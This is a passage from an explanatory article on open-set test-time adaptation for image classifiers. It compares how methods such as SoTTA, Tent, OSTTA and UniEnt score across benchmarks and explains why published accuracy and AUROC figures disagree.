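*SoTTA* now had the lowest accuracy in the table but by far the best AUROC. UniEnt's AUROC was well below 50%, so it usually gave unknown images higher scores than known ones.

Li and Shelhamer do not explain the reversal. For UniEnt, the cause may be that the known objects are paintings and toys, while the unknown ones appear in ordinary photographs. If the photographs are closer to the source model's prototypes, UniEnt puts many images in the wrong group, and its opposing updates push the model in the wrong direction. SoTTA's success is harder to explain, because its AUROC was only 47.1% when the same unknown images, with added corruption, were used alongside ImageNet-C. A method's rank on house numbers is therefore poor evidence of how it would perform on a different kind of shift.

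### Why published results disagree

Some disagreements come from what the researchers count. In the main comparison, *SoTTA*'s accuracy on known classes is 86.3%, but it falls to 61.4% if every image its filter rejects counts as an error. The first figure applies to an application that answers for every image, and the second to one that withholds answers for rejected images.

*Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* uses the stricter count, and its final score is the harmonic mean of the resulting accuracy and the share of unknown images rejected. It adds the same filter, based on how close an image is to the classifier's class weights, to all methods that cannot recognise unknown classes themselves, including *Tent*.

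| Harmonic mean on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Pure noise | House numbers | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.8 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| *Tent* with the common filter | 50.6 | 76.4 | 71.6 |
| OSTTA | 21.8 | 49.7 | 42.9 |
| UniEnt | 47.5 | 73.9 | 71.1 |
| The paper's own method, ReNC | 88.4 | 83.6 | 72.6 |

OSTTA and UniEnt both did worse than *Tent* with all five kinds of unwanted image in the CIFAR-10-C tests. When the researchers used the original measures, their results for both methods were consistent with the earlier papers, so the stricter count probably explains much of the change. The paper states that both methods do worse than *Tent* on nearly all its benchmarks, but in its ImageNet-C results, OSTTA did better than *Tent* with each of the three kinds of unwanted image.

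Resets and batch sizes can also change the results. The next table compares AUROCs from three tests on CIFAR-10-C with corrupted house numbers. The first column comes from Li and Shelhamer, the second from Zhao and colleagues, and the third from *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*.

| AUROC (%) | Resets, batches of 200 | No resets, batches of 200 | No resets, batches of 100 |
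|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 77.9 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| *Tent* | 70.0 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| SAR | 80.9 | not tested | 66.2 |
| EATA | not tested | 84.3 | 55.4 |
| OSTTA | 74.5 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| UniEnt | 87.2 | 92.3 | 92.2 |

The source models also have almost identical accuracies, so all three tests probably used the same network, even though the papers describe it differently. Tent did better with resets, but UniEnt did worse, perhaps because each reset erases the separation that UniEnt's updates built up.

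The 29-point gap for EATA is harder to explain. Neither test resets the model, and both papers give the same step size for EATA. The listed settings differ mainly in batch size. Smaller batches mean noisier statistics and more updates, but this hardly affected OSTTA or UniEnt. Implementation details may matter more than the published settings.

Different networks and step sizes produce even larger gaps:

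- Gong and colleagues measured 39.8% for *SoTTA* on a clean ImageNet-C stream, and Li and Shelhamer measured 6.8%. The higher figure comes from a ResNet-18 that appears to have adapted to each corruption separately, and the lower one from a ResNet-50 that went through all 15 without a reset. A larger network would not normally do so much worse, so accumulated damage is the likelier cause.
- EATA reached 23.5% on a clean CIFAR-100-C stream in the tests by Gong and colleagues, but 60.6% in those by Zhao and colleagues, where half the images were unknown. The second test used a step size one-fifth as large, and its source model started at 53.3% instead of 33.2%.
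- *Tent* scored 45.8% on ImageNet-C with similar unknown classes in the tests by Zhao and colleagues and 5.6% in those by Li and Shelhamer. Both used a ResNet-50 and batches of 64. The first network had learned from altered images during training, which made it more robust before it adapted (28.2% against 18.2%).

Results also vary between runs. Gong and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, and SAR's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with similar unknown classes had a standard deviation of 8.8 points. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* reports results from a single random seed, so a lead of one or two points there could be due to chance.

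### What synthetic corruptions leave out

In these tests, a program applies one corruption at full strength to thousands of images and then switches to the next. Real fog thickens gradually and hides distant objects more than near ones. Fog, darkness and a dirty lens may also affect a camera at the same time.

Most tests also shuffle the objects, whereas consecutive frames from a real camera tend to show the same ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* includes a test with only one class in each batch. With a vision transformer and small corrupted images from 200 classes, *Tent*'s accuracy fell from 26.5% with mixed classes to 14.9%, while the source model, which does not adapt, scored 22.1%. The best adaptation method reached 23.3%, only 1.2 percentage points above the source model.

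Li and Shelhamer also did not test shares of unknown images below 25%, so their results do not cover cases where unknown objects are rare. The contamination example suggests that a moderately accurate filter may be adequate in those cases. The benchmark contains no pure noise or crafted images either, which caused some of the largest losses in earlier tests.

Evidence from real weather is sparse. UniEnt and ROSETTA barely differed from *Tent* in the street-scene test by Zhao and colleagues, but the model saw only 400 images per condition, once each, which left little time for damage to build up or for a filter to prevent it. Outside image recognition, *Beyond Clean Data* (Wang, Wang and Gao, 2026) applies the same kind of contaminated stream to time series, such as the sensor readings used to recognise human activities.
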